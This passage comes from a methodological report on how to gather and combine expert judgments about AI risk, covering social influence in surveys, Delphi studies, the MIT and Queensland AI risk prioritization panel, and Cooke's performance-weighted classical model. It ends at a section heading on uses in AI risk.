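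*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, by Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), explains part of the conflict. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, comparing groups where a few people had most of the influence with groups where influence was more even. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few extremely high values, because it kept those values from dominating the average, and tended to hurt otherwise. Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone can include dates centuries away, so concentrated influence might improve their average. But organisers can get much of the same protection without social influence by reporting the median.

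### The dispute over the summit's reading list

Preventing AI-enabled human takeover was the top choice for extra resources among attendees of the February 2026 summit. The reader who complained that the organisers had invited a like-minded circle also argued that the organisers had helped to produce this result. He said they gave attendees memos in which prominent members of that circle promoted work on human takeover, polled the attendees, and then presented the answers as what leaders in the field believed. He thought the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

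An organiser agreed that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some attendees answered the survey after reading those memos. He didn't have complete data, but he thought many had probably answered before they engaged with the memos and before the full agenda came out. He also thought many would have considered the questions long before the summit. The organisers had highlighted some memos in the reading list at first, but they soon ordered the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones received fewer votes.

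The organiser's best reply is the point about timing, which the dates of the survey responses could confirm or refute. Ordering memos by votes is a weaker defence, because early votes influence what later readers see. Lorenz and colleagues mention an artificial music market in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it. The votes may show what attendees found persuasive, but they aren't independent evidence of what attendees already believed.

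A fairly small influence could have changed the order. Human takeover scored +0.78, only 0.27 points more than work on "better futures". If the memos raised the human takeover scores of half the attendees by 0.54 points, they account for the whole gap. To account for the entire +0.78, they would have to have raised those attendees' scores by 1.56 points, which is hard to believe. The finding that attendees wanted more resources for work on human takeover is therefore much more reliable than its lead over "better futures".

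Evidence from another event partly supports both sides. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience the same questions before and after an hour-long event about the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The speaker was Soares, who leads a research institute that argues for this view. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk, assuming largely unimpeded AI development, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and confidence also rose.

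Familiarity with the arguments made a large difference. Nine of the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about them raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This fits the organiser's claim that people who have already thought about a subject are harder to sway, though ten people are too few to establish it. Summit attendees were also answering a different kind of question, about which work needs more money, and a person may have no settled view on that even if they have one on how dangerous AI is.

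The organisers could compare answers given before the memos appeared with those given after. With about 30 people in each group, and scores that typically vary by 0.8 points, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points or more. Early and late respondents may also differ in other ways. Even if the two groups agreed, both could have absorbed the same ideas from the same people years earlier.

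### How much do practitioners defer to one another?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were adjusting their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive toward one another's as if each had thought the matter through, when all their knowledge might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He reported no measurement of this.

A small survey from the same month, October 2022, gives some support. In it, 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI safety named the people they deferred to most on the subject. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Two of the next four names, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, belonged to a group whose views, the organisers thought, depended on assumptions similar to Cotra's.

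Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not represent the forums, let alone the field. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and the most influential people may have changed since. Respondents' claims that they defer to themselves are also hard to verify. One participant later wrote that they might have claimed an independent view when they had partly picked up the beliefs of people around them.

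Hardly anyone has measured how correlated safety practitioners' errors are, and counting whom they defer to doesn't measure it. The number of people they follow matters as well as the amount of deference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 50 respondents think independently and the other 20 repeat somebody else's estimate. If all 20 repeat the same person, the 50 answers are equivalent to 5.8 independent ones. If they divide evenly among four independent people, the answers are equivalent to about 19. This assumes the people they follow are no more accurate than anyone else. If those people are much better informed, deference may still improve the average, but a ministry could learn as much by asking them directly.

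### Getting more independent answers

Organisers can collect answers before they circulate a reading list or start a discussion, and record when each answer arrives. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that estimates made without social influence are especially valuable. Organisers can then hold a discussion and collect answers again, as long as they keep the first answers and publish both sets.

They can also ask each respondent for two numbers, an independent impression that sets aside other people's opinions and an all-things-considered view that gives those opinions whatever weight they deserve. The all-things-considered view is usually the better basis for a person's own decisions, but averaging such views can count one opinion many times. Suppose a prominent researcher puts a risk at 40% and four colleagues independently put it at 10%. The independent impressions average 16%. If each colleague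 moves halfway towards the researcher, to 25%, the average rises to 28%, and the researcher's opinion has 60% of the weight instead of 20%.

Respondents can't always tell where their own views came from, so it also helps to ask for sources. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways to word the answer. A respondent might say that she spent 30 minutes putting her own numbers into a published forecasting model without checking all its assumptions, or that she has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. If 30 of 50 respondents named the same report, a ministry would do better to examine that report than to count their answers as 30 separate opinions.

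*Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should combine the opinions of experts who share information. Suppose 50 experts estimate the cost of an outside audit. All have read a report that puts it at $200,000, and each has seen one private quote. The quotes average $400,000. If every expert gives the report and their own quote equal weight, the estimates average $300,000, so the report has as much influence as all the quotes together. A statistical correction that counts the report and each quote once would give about $396,000.

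Organisers rarely know so exactly what respondents share, but they can learn something about it by asking each respondent to predict the others' answers. The decision researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a correction that uses these predictions. In the audit example, each expert knows that the others have read the report but hasn't seen their quotes, so she uses her own estimate as her best guess at what those quotes show. Her prediction of the group's average therefore lies halfway between the report's figure and her own estimate. The predictions average $250,000, which is $50,000 below the actual average. A simple version of the correction raises the average by the same amount, to $350,000, which is still too low but closer to what all the evidence supports.

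For questions with a few fixed answers, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted. If 60% say that a safeguard works, but respondents expected 75% to say so, the method selects "doesn't work". They reasoned that people who know why a common belief is wrong often also know that it is common, while those who hold it may not know the objection.

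Both corrections depend on respondents' ability to predict one another's answers. People who overestimate how many others share their opinion would distort the result. Even experienced forecasters can mistake a predicted share of votes for a probability, as the confusion over the LEAP panel's question shows. Organisers could first try the corrections on questions that will resolve within a few months, to see whether they beat a plain average or majority vote.

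## What does a Delphi study add?

Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously several times, rather than once as in a plain survey, and between rounds they see the group's answers and the reasons behind them. The method is meant to provide the benefits of discussion, such as learning facts that others know, without the pressure to agree with the most senior or most stubborn person in the group.

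The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, first used the Delphi method in the early 1950s in a study for the US Air Force. *Die Grundlagen der Delphi-Methode* (Häder and Häder, 1994) recounts that the experts had to think like a Soviet planner, choose the best American industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut arms production by a given amount. No data could settle these questions, and the same is true of many questions about AI. The method has since spread far beyond defence. Khodyakov (2023) reports about 20,000 articles that used or discussed it, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals.

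### How the rounds work

*Making better decisions in groups* describes the classic procedure. Each participant privately gives an opinion and the reasons for it. A moderator compiles an anonymous summary, and the participants read it and may change their answers. The process repeats until the participants agree or reach a stopping point the organisers set in advance. The final result is usually an average or a distribution, so the participants don't have to agree on a single answer.

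| Feature | What it is meant to cure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Deferring to powerful colleagues, or defending a position taken in public | Readers can't tell which comments come from the best-informed people |
| Repetition | Hasty first answers and misread questions | People drop out, or leave their answers alone to save time |
| Feedback | Not knowing facts and arguments that others know | People move towards the average without a good reason |
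| Statistical summary | Pressure to reach a single verdict | An average can hide two opposed camps |

In a Delphi study, the reasons experts give matter as much as their estimates. Suppose nine experts put the chance that a certain company's model will be stolen next year at 5%, and a tenth says 30% because he knows of a break-in the others haven't heard about. A plain survey would report an average of 7.5%. In a Delphi study, he can describe the break-in anonymously, and the others can raise their estimates. If he gives no reason, they see only an outlier, and he may decide he was wrong and lower his estimate to 5%.

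### The record against other methods

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Rowe and Wright. They compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which members answer separately and researchers combine the answers, much as in a plain survey. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods.

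If Delphi and statistical groups were equally good, the chance of Delphi winning at least 12 of the 14 studies that favored one method would be less than 1%. If Delphi and discussion groups were equally good, the chance of Delphi winning at least five of six would be about 11%, so that result could easily be luck. Both calculations treat the studies as independent, and a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were.

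Woudenberg's 1991 review of 14 studies is much less encouraging. Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, quotes his conclusion that accuracy depends largely on things other than the method, including the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. Woudenberg also doubted that repeating the same exercise would give much the same answer.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Woudenberg mainly compared Delphi with methods in which people interact, and Rowe and Wright's evidence is also weaker for that comparison. The 12-to-2 result bears on a choice ministries often face, whether to ask experts once or several times. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* and *Delphi* (1991), an earlier review by Rowe, Wright and Bolger, both warn that laboratory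 versions differ so much from the original method that it is hard to generalise about Delphi.

Testing a ranking is harder still. In one experiment, participants had to decide which equipment a crew stranded on the Moon would need, and the Delphi groups came closest to the answer given by NASA's experts. Woudenberg questioned whether NASA's answer was the right one. The same objection would apply to testing a ranking of AI risks against another panel's ranking.

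### Why convergence is not accuracy

Häder describes two experiments from 1994 and 1995 in which 20 and 32 people estimated the results of opinion polls over three rounds. The group's error shrank in 37 of the 58 tasks and grew in the other 21. In 12 tasks, the true figure lay outside the range of final estimates. Answers moved further towards the group's previous average than towards the truth in 159 of 192 comparisons (the table's printed total is 149, but its rows add up to 159).

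These conditions were hard for the method because participants saw averages and measures of spread but no reasons for the answers, and some were first-year medical students who knew little about social research. Häder also points out, as Farrell did about the Zurich experiment, that moving towards the average can reduce a person's error.

Whether the group as a whole becomes more accurate depends on which participants change their estimates. In this invented example, the true value is 20, and some of the five participants move their estimates halfway towards the group's average of 40.

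| Who moves | Estimates afterwards | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18, 20, 22, 60, 80 | 40 |
| Everyone | 29, 30, 31, 50, 60 | 40 |
| Only the two who were far off | 18, 20, 22, 50, 60 | 34 |
| Only the three who were nearly right | 29, 30, 31, 60, 80 | 46 |

When everyone moves toward the group's average by the same proportion, agreement increases but the average stays as wrong as before. The average improves when the people who know least move the most. Häder thinks this often happens because people have some sense of how reliable their own estimates are. Earlier experiments found that participants who rated themselves as more competent did estimate better. This is less certain for AI catastrophes, where nobody has many past results to learn from and confidence may reflect conviction more than knowledge.

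Measures of consensus can also mislead. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) examined how features of a study affect nine such measures. The flexibility of the experts' opinions strongly affected most of them, while the number of questions made almost no difference. An accommodating panel can therefore show more consensus than a stubborn one with the same evidence.

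### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Besides safety practitioners, the participants included policy advisers, risk managers and specialists in AI ethics. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

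The team invited 826 people from its own database and through nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The remaining participants, up to 109 of the 272, came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which a response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who put themselves forward may be more worried than other experts.

To rate a risk's severity over the next five years, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations". They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. As in the IAPS survey of research areas, different people rated different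 items, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject.

Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, as well as anonymous comments, with summaries above them. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, 125 people claimed expertise, and the feedback on experts' reasoning contained 12 comments. The AI-generated summary above those comments began with the most concerned experts. A few people who write a lot can have considerable influence in this format.

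The team also pre-filled each person's previous answers, which saved effort but made it easy to change nothing. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect a settled opinion or a skipped question. The paper gives only the final severity estimates, so readers can't tell whether the extra rounds changed the ranking. The data are public, so an analyst could compare the rounds for the 214 people who completed all three.

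The written comments prevented at least one serious misreading. The experts gave low severity ratings to the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer, and a plain survey would probably have reported this as a low priority. Their comments showed that many had struggled with the question, because the severity scale covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment but not to AI. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the experts thought it unimportant.

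### How firm is the top five?

The five highest risks under business as usual have almost identical severity scores on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | People claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
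| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

The intervals are for the chance of catastrophe, not the severity scores. All five include 17% and 18%, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 standard errors, so the experts probably saw a greater chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The order of the three risks in between is much less certain.

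The severity scores are even weaker grounds for ranking the risks. The gap between first and fifth is 0.05 points. That gap would reach two standard errors only if individual experts' scores typically varied by about 0.17 points or less, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. A ministry can treat the five risks as a group, but it has no reason to put dangerous capabilities ahead of power centralization based on these scores.

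Which column the ministry reads also matters. An average severity score can be high because many experts expect serious but limited harm. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of each of the five severity levels, for an average of 3.0. Another has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of each of the two levels below it and a 10% chance of "minor" harm, for an average of 3.5. The second risk ranks higher, although it is half as likely to be catastrophic. Similarly, in the study, AI that pursues its own goals had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, a higher chance than false information had, but did not reach the top five for average severity.

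The score also adds one point for each step up the scale, even though "substantial" harm means one to 99 deaths, "severe" harm means up to a million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million. A minister whose main concern is mass death should look at the chance of catastrophic harm instead.

A separate question let all 272 participants, regardless of expertise, choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest severity score, was not in the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity.

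Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily for people outside the field, or that the severity scale leaves out part of what worries experts. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers either directly. The low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that overreliance does little damage.

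### Do 18 of 24 risks have a 10% chance of catastrophe?

Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, which is its most quotable finding. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists this first among its takeaways, under a heading that presents the probabilities as facts about the risks. Saeri and colleagues are more careful in a footnote, where they write that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks. Small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below that level.

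"Catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state and the worldwide collapse of democracy. The team concedes that these may not be equally bad and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The 10% figure doesn't show which of these outcomes the experts had in mind, though they would require quite different preparations.

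The team also made a late change to the financial threshold, raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the questionnaire on six experts who talked through their answers. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low, since some harms already cost more than that every year. But the team left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. With the original threshold, more risks would probably have been above 10%.

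Experts may also have disagreed about whether to add up losses over time. One wrote that it would be extremely hard to keep losses from discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. That comes to exactly $100 billion over five years, so this expert may have been adding up yearly losses to see whether they reached the threshold. Another expert might have reserved "catastrophic" for a single disaster. Adding up losses could also help explain why environmental harm, which builds up gradually, kept a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

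The response scale may have raised the percentages. An expert who had no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each level 20, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. Partition dependence, the pull towards an even split, would affect experts who did have a view in the same way, but less strongly. If someone thought the chance was 2% but gave the even split half the weight, they would report 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, just above the headline's threshold.

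The study cannot test this inference, because everyone used the same five levels. If correct, it would help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. But the experts did distinguish between risks, and mitigations cut the figure for dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, so they were not simply dividing their points evenly. A split ballot could test the inference by giving half the panel a scale with several levels above a million deaths. If that half put a higher total probability above a million deaths than the other half did, the scale would be responsible for part of the result. If the effect were similar for every risk, it would inflate the percentages without changing the ranking much.

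A mean of 10% also doesn't imply that a typical expert said 10%. If 20 out of 100 experts gave 50% and the other 80 gave 1%, the mean would be 10.8%. The experts disagreed sharply about catastrophe, so some skew like this is plausible. Publishing the median for each risk would show how much there was.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories also overlap, so a single event could account for part of several percentages. An AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics would cause harm by making other disasters more likely.

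The paper compares its figures with forecasts twice, leaving very different impressions. In the main text, it describes the panel's judgments as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a loose standard, since the panel's 10% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1% to 100%. In a footnote, it reports that forecasting tournaments gave much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's figure is about 30 to 1,000 times higher.

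Part of that gap comes from differing definitions, because one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that their own panel had no record of accurate forecasting.

MIT's summary also states that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. The paper supports a similar claim with guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. Dam engineers can compare their estimates with records of past failures, which the panel could not do for most of these risks. Still, the case for action doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 1% chance of an event that kills a million people would mean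 10,000 expected deaths.

The results for the second scenario are harder to use. Even with mitigations, the experts put five risks above 10%: three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and power centralization). They put AI that pursues its own goals at 9%, which is too close to the others to justify leaving it off a list of persistent dangers. The team described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The fall in a risk's score is therefore not an estimate of the effect of any particular policy.

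### Looking for disagreement instead

The organisers of a Policy Delphi want to map the options and the arguments about them, and they don't expect the panel to agree. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on European AI policy in 2024 and reported it in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, but only 12 in both.

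The team did not show the panel the first round's results in full, and it let new people join for the second round, which asked different questions. Participants therefore had little chance to revise an earlier answer after seeing other people's reasons. This makes the exercise closer to two linked surveys, so the favourable results in Rowe and Wright's review can't be applied to it. It also had only one or two industry respondents in each round, so it provides little evidence of companies' views.

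The Delphi study's main strength is that experts rated the probability and desirability of policies separately. They considered some policies, such as a greater role for citizens in governing AI, more desirable than likely. A question about "priority" would have combined the two judgments, so a low rank could have meant either that experts disliked a policy or that they thought it unlikely to happen.

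Ojanen and colleagues did report one consensus, that European AI rules will stay useful over time mainly if authorities implement and enforce them well, more than because of their scope or technical detail. But "consensus" had a different meaning here than in the MIT and Queensland study. Ojanen and colleagues called agreement high when more than 80% of respondents chose one of two neighbouring answers, such as "likely" or "very likely". Saeri and colleagues, who tested for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility but not on severity, required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.)

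The same answers can pass one test and fail the other. If 15% of a panel choose 3 on a five-point scale, 40% choose 4 and 45% choose 5, that counts as high consensus under the European rule, because 85% chose 4 or 5. It does not count as consensus under the other rule, because only 40% chose the median, 4. A ministry that reads "the experts reached consensus" also needs to know which rule was used.

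The European team used ranking questions in the first round and dropped them for the second. Respondents had said that the questions were difficult and that many options deserved the same rank.

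## Does weighting experts by their scores on test questions help?

Most Delphi studies count every participant's final estimate equally, although some people are far better at estimating than others. Performance-weighted expert judgment gives more weight to the estimates of people who did well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it in more than 100 expert panels, on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and sea-level rise.

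The main reason to test experts is that reputation poorly predicts how well they estimate. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance. AI survey organisers who invite people they consider leading experts rely on much the same signals.

### How the classical model works

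Experts answer the seed questions in the same format as the target questions, which are the ones the organisers need answered. A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and asks for a number they can estimate but not look up, such as a figure in a report due next month. General-knowledge questions, such as "What is the population of Venice?", don't work, because experts do no better on them than anyone else.

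For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst then counts how many true values landed in each interval. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these counts with the stated probabilities:

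T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fall in interval k, and pₖ is the probability of that interval. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so a higher score is better.

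The information score rewards narrow ranges:

I = average over the seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

For each question, the analyst sets a range of possible answers that includes every expert's numbers and the true value, with an extra 10% on each side. The term rₖ is the share of that range that interval k covers. An expert who puts 90% of the probability in a small part of the range gets a high score.

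Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get zero weight. The analyst scores the weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were a single expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the panel the best combined score. The panel's answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

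### An example with ten seed questions

If a well-calibrated expert answers ten seed questions, an average of 0.5 true values should fall in each outer interval and 4.5 in each inner one. The table shows the calibration scores for some possible results.

| True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | What the expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | Came close to the expected pattern |
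| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Was never surprised, perhaps because the ranges were too wide |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | Was surprised three times |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | 0.06 | Usually guessed too low |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | Gave ranges that were much too narrow |

Ten questions are enough to catch severe overconfidence, but they distinguish poorly between good experts. The results in the first and third rows differ by only one true value, which could easily be luck, yet one score is more than twice the other.

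Suppose a panel consists of only the experts in the top and bottom rows. On a typical question with a range from 0 to 100, the top-row expert answers 20, 40 and 60, and the bottom-row expert answers 35, 40 and 45.

| | Wide ranges (1, 4, 4, 1) | Narrow ranges (3, 2, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.3% | 0.7% |
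| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The narrow ranges have three times the information score, but this hardly matters when the calibration scores differ by a factor of more than 400. Colson and Cooke report that in real panels, too, information scores typically vary by a factor of about three within a study, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude.

In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. Based on the experts' scores on 13 test questions, two of them received 65% and 35% of the weight and the other seven received none. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

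### The validation record

Most of the experts in these studies were badly calibrated. Cooke and Goossens published the data from the first 45 studies in 2008, and Colson and Cooke analysed 33 later ones. Of the 320 experts in those 33 studies, 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that after the later collection grew to 49 studies, 133 of 516 experts, or 26%, scored above 0.05.

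These figures may be too harsh, because the formula treats the seed questions as independent. If several questions depend on the same surprise, such as an unexpected recession, a good expert can miss them all. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. Dependence is a less convincing explanation for the lowest scores. An expert with a score of 0.0001 would still get only about 0.014 if the seed questions carried half as much information as the formula assumes.

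In an "in-sample" test, analysts score a panel on the same seed questions they used to set its weights. The weighted panel had a better combined score (calibration × information) on this test than the equally weighted panel in 31 of the 33 studies. But analysts chose the weights to do well on those questions, so the result doesn't show that the weights would do well on others.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage would hold "out of sample", on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested the panel on the missing question. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, weighting would do at least that well by chance about 21% of the time.

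Cooke replied in *Response to discussants* (2008) that removing questions one at a time is biased against weighting, because it gives more weight to experts who answered the removed question badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) with a coin and a simpler weighting rule. One expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives heads a 68% chance on a toss that came up tails. Removing a head produces the opposite error, so the weighted forecast favours the wrong side whichever toss is removed.

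Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, used one half to set the weights and the other to test them, then swapped the halves. Later studies used about 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight used to set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports the largest of these tests.

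| Out-of-sample test | Comparisons | Wins for weighting | Chance of at least as many wins if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen: one question removed at a time | 14 | 9 | 21% |
| Cooke, 2008: halves | 26, from 13 studies | 20 | 0.5% |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017: 80% and 20% | 33 | 26 | 0.07% |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020: 80% and 20% | 49 | 42 | Less than 0.0001% |

Cooke printed 0.12% for the halves, which is the chance of 21 or more wins. The 49 studies include the 33, so the last two rows are not independent evidence. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, removed one question at a time from larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for weighting in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke point out large differences between some of Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

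Overall, the evidence favours weighting because it makes estimates more precise, though not better calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 for weighted panels and 0.54 for equally weighted ones. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both did well, but the weighted panels gave narrower ranges. Weighting is therefore less useful to a ministry mainly worried about missing an extreme outcome than to one that needs a precise estimate for a budget.

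*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a 2022 paper, objects that such comparisons favour the classical model because they judge the results by its own formula. Testing on new questions doesn't remove that advantage, but it disappears under a simpler measure, the distance between the panel's median and the true value. Colson and Cooke cite an out-of-sample study of earlier panels in which the weighted median was closer to the true value in 74% of predictions.

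Weighting experts by performance made the panel's median only slightly more accurate. Cooke and colleagues found that simply averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panel, and 1.46 times as large as those of a panel that combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Moving from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by a factor of about 1.13, and this was on the seed questions that had set the weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which organisers can do without seed questions.

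### Is the difference between experts real?

To test whether high scores were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the experts' answers within each panel. Each invented expert received one real expert's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. If the experts' scores differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

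This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at questions of the same type, but weaker evidence that a single study can identify them. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. For seven of the eight, that weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests validate the method, not any particular set of weights.

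The method can also give one expert all the weight, as it did in 13 or 15 of the 33 studies, depending on the version of the model. The resulting estimate may be the best available, but a minister who is told that it came from "a panel of ten experts" should also know that nine of them had no effect on it.

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. The calibration score is based on the whole set of answers, so an expert could offset several ranges that are too narrow by making others far too wide. The cut-off is part of a design that rewards honesty over many more than ten questions.

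Scoring each question separately, as the Brier score does, avoids this problem, but a perfectly calibrated expert can then score worse than a badly calibrated one who is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Cooke gives the example of a rain forecaster who is always on the right side of 50% but is badly calibrated. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer that forecaster, while an insurer who needs accurate probabilities should prefer the calibrated one.

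### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is related to the classical model but is cheaper, and organisers can run it online. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the steps. Experts first study the material alone and give an estimate with reasons. They then see one another's estimates and hold a moderated discussion of the main disagreements. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

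The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, without pushing people towards agreement. Unlike in a classic Delphi study, experts talk to one another directly, so a confident speaker can have more influence. Organisers can add seed questions and weight the answers by experts' scores on them, but many take an unweighted average. Hanea and colleagues reported in 2016 that this kind of discussion made answers more accurate. As with Delphi, though, better individual answers don't guarantee a better average.

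### Uses in AI risk

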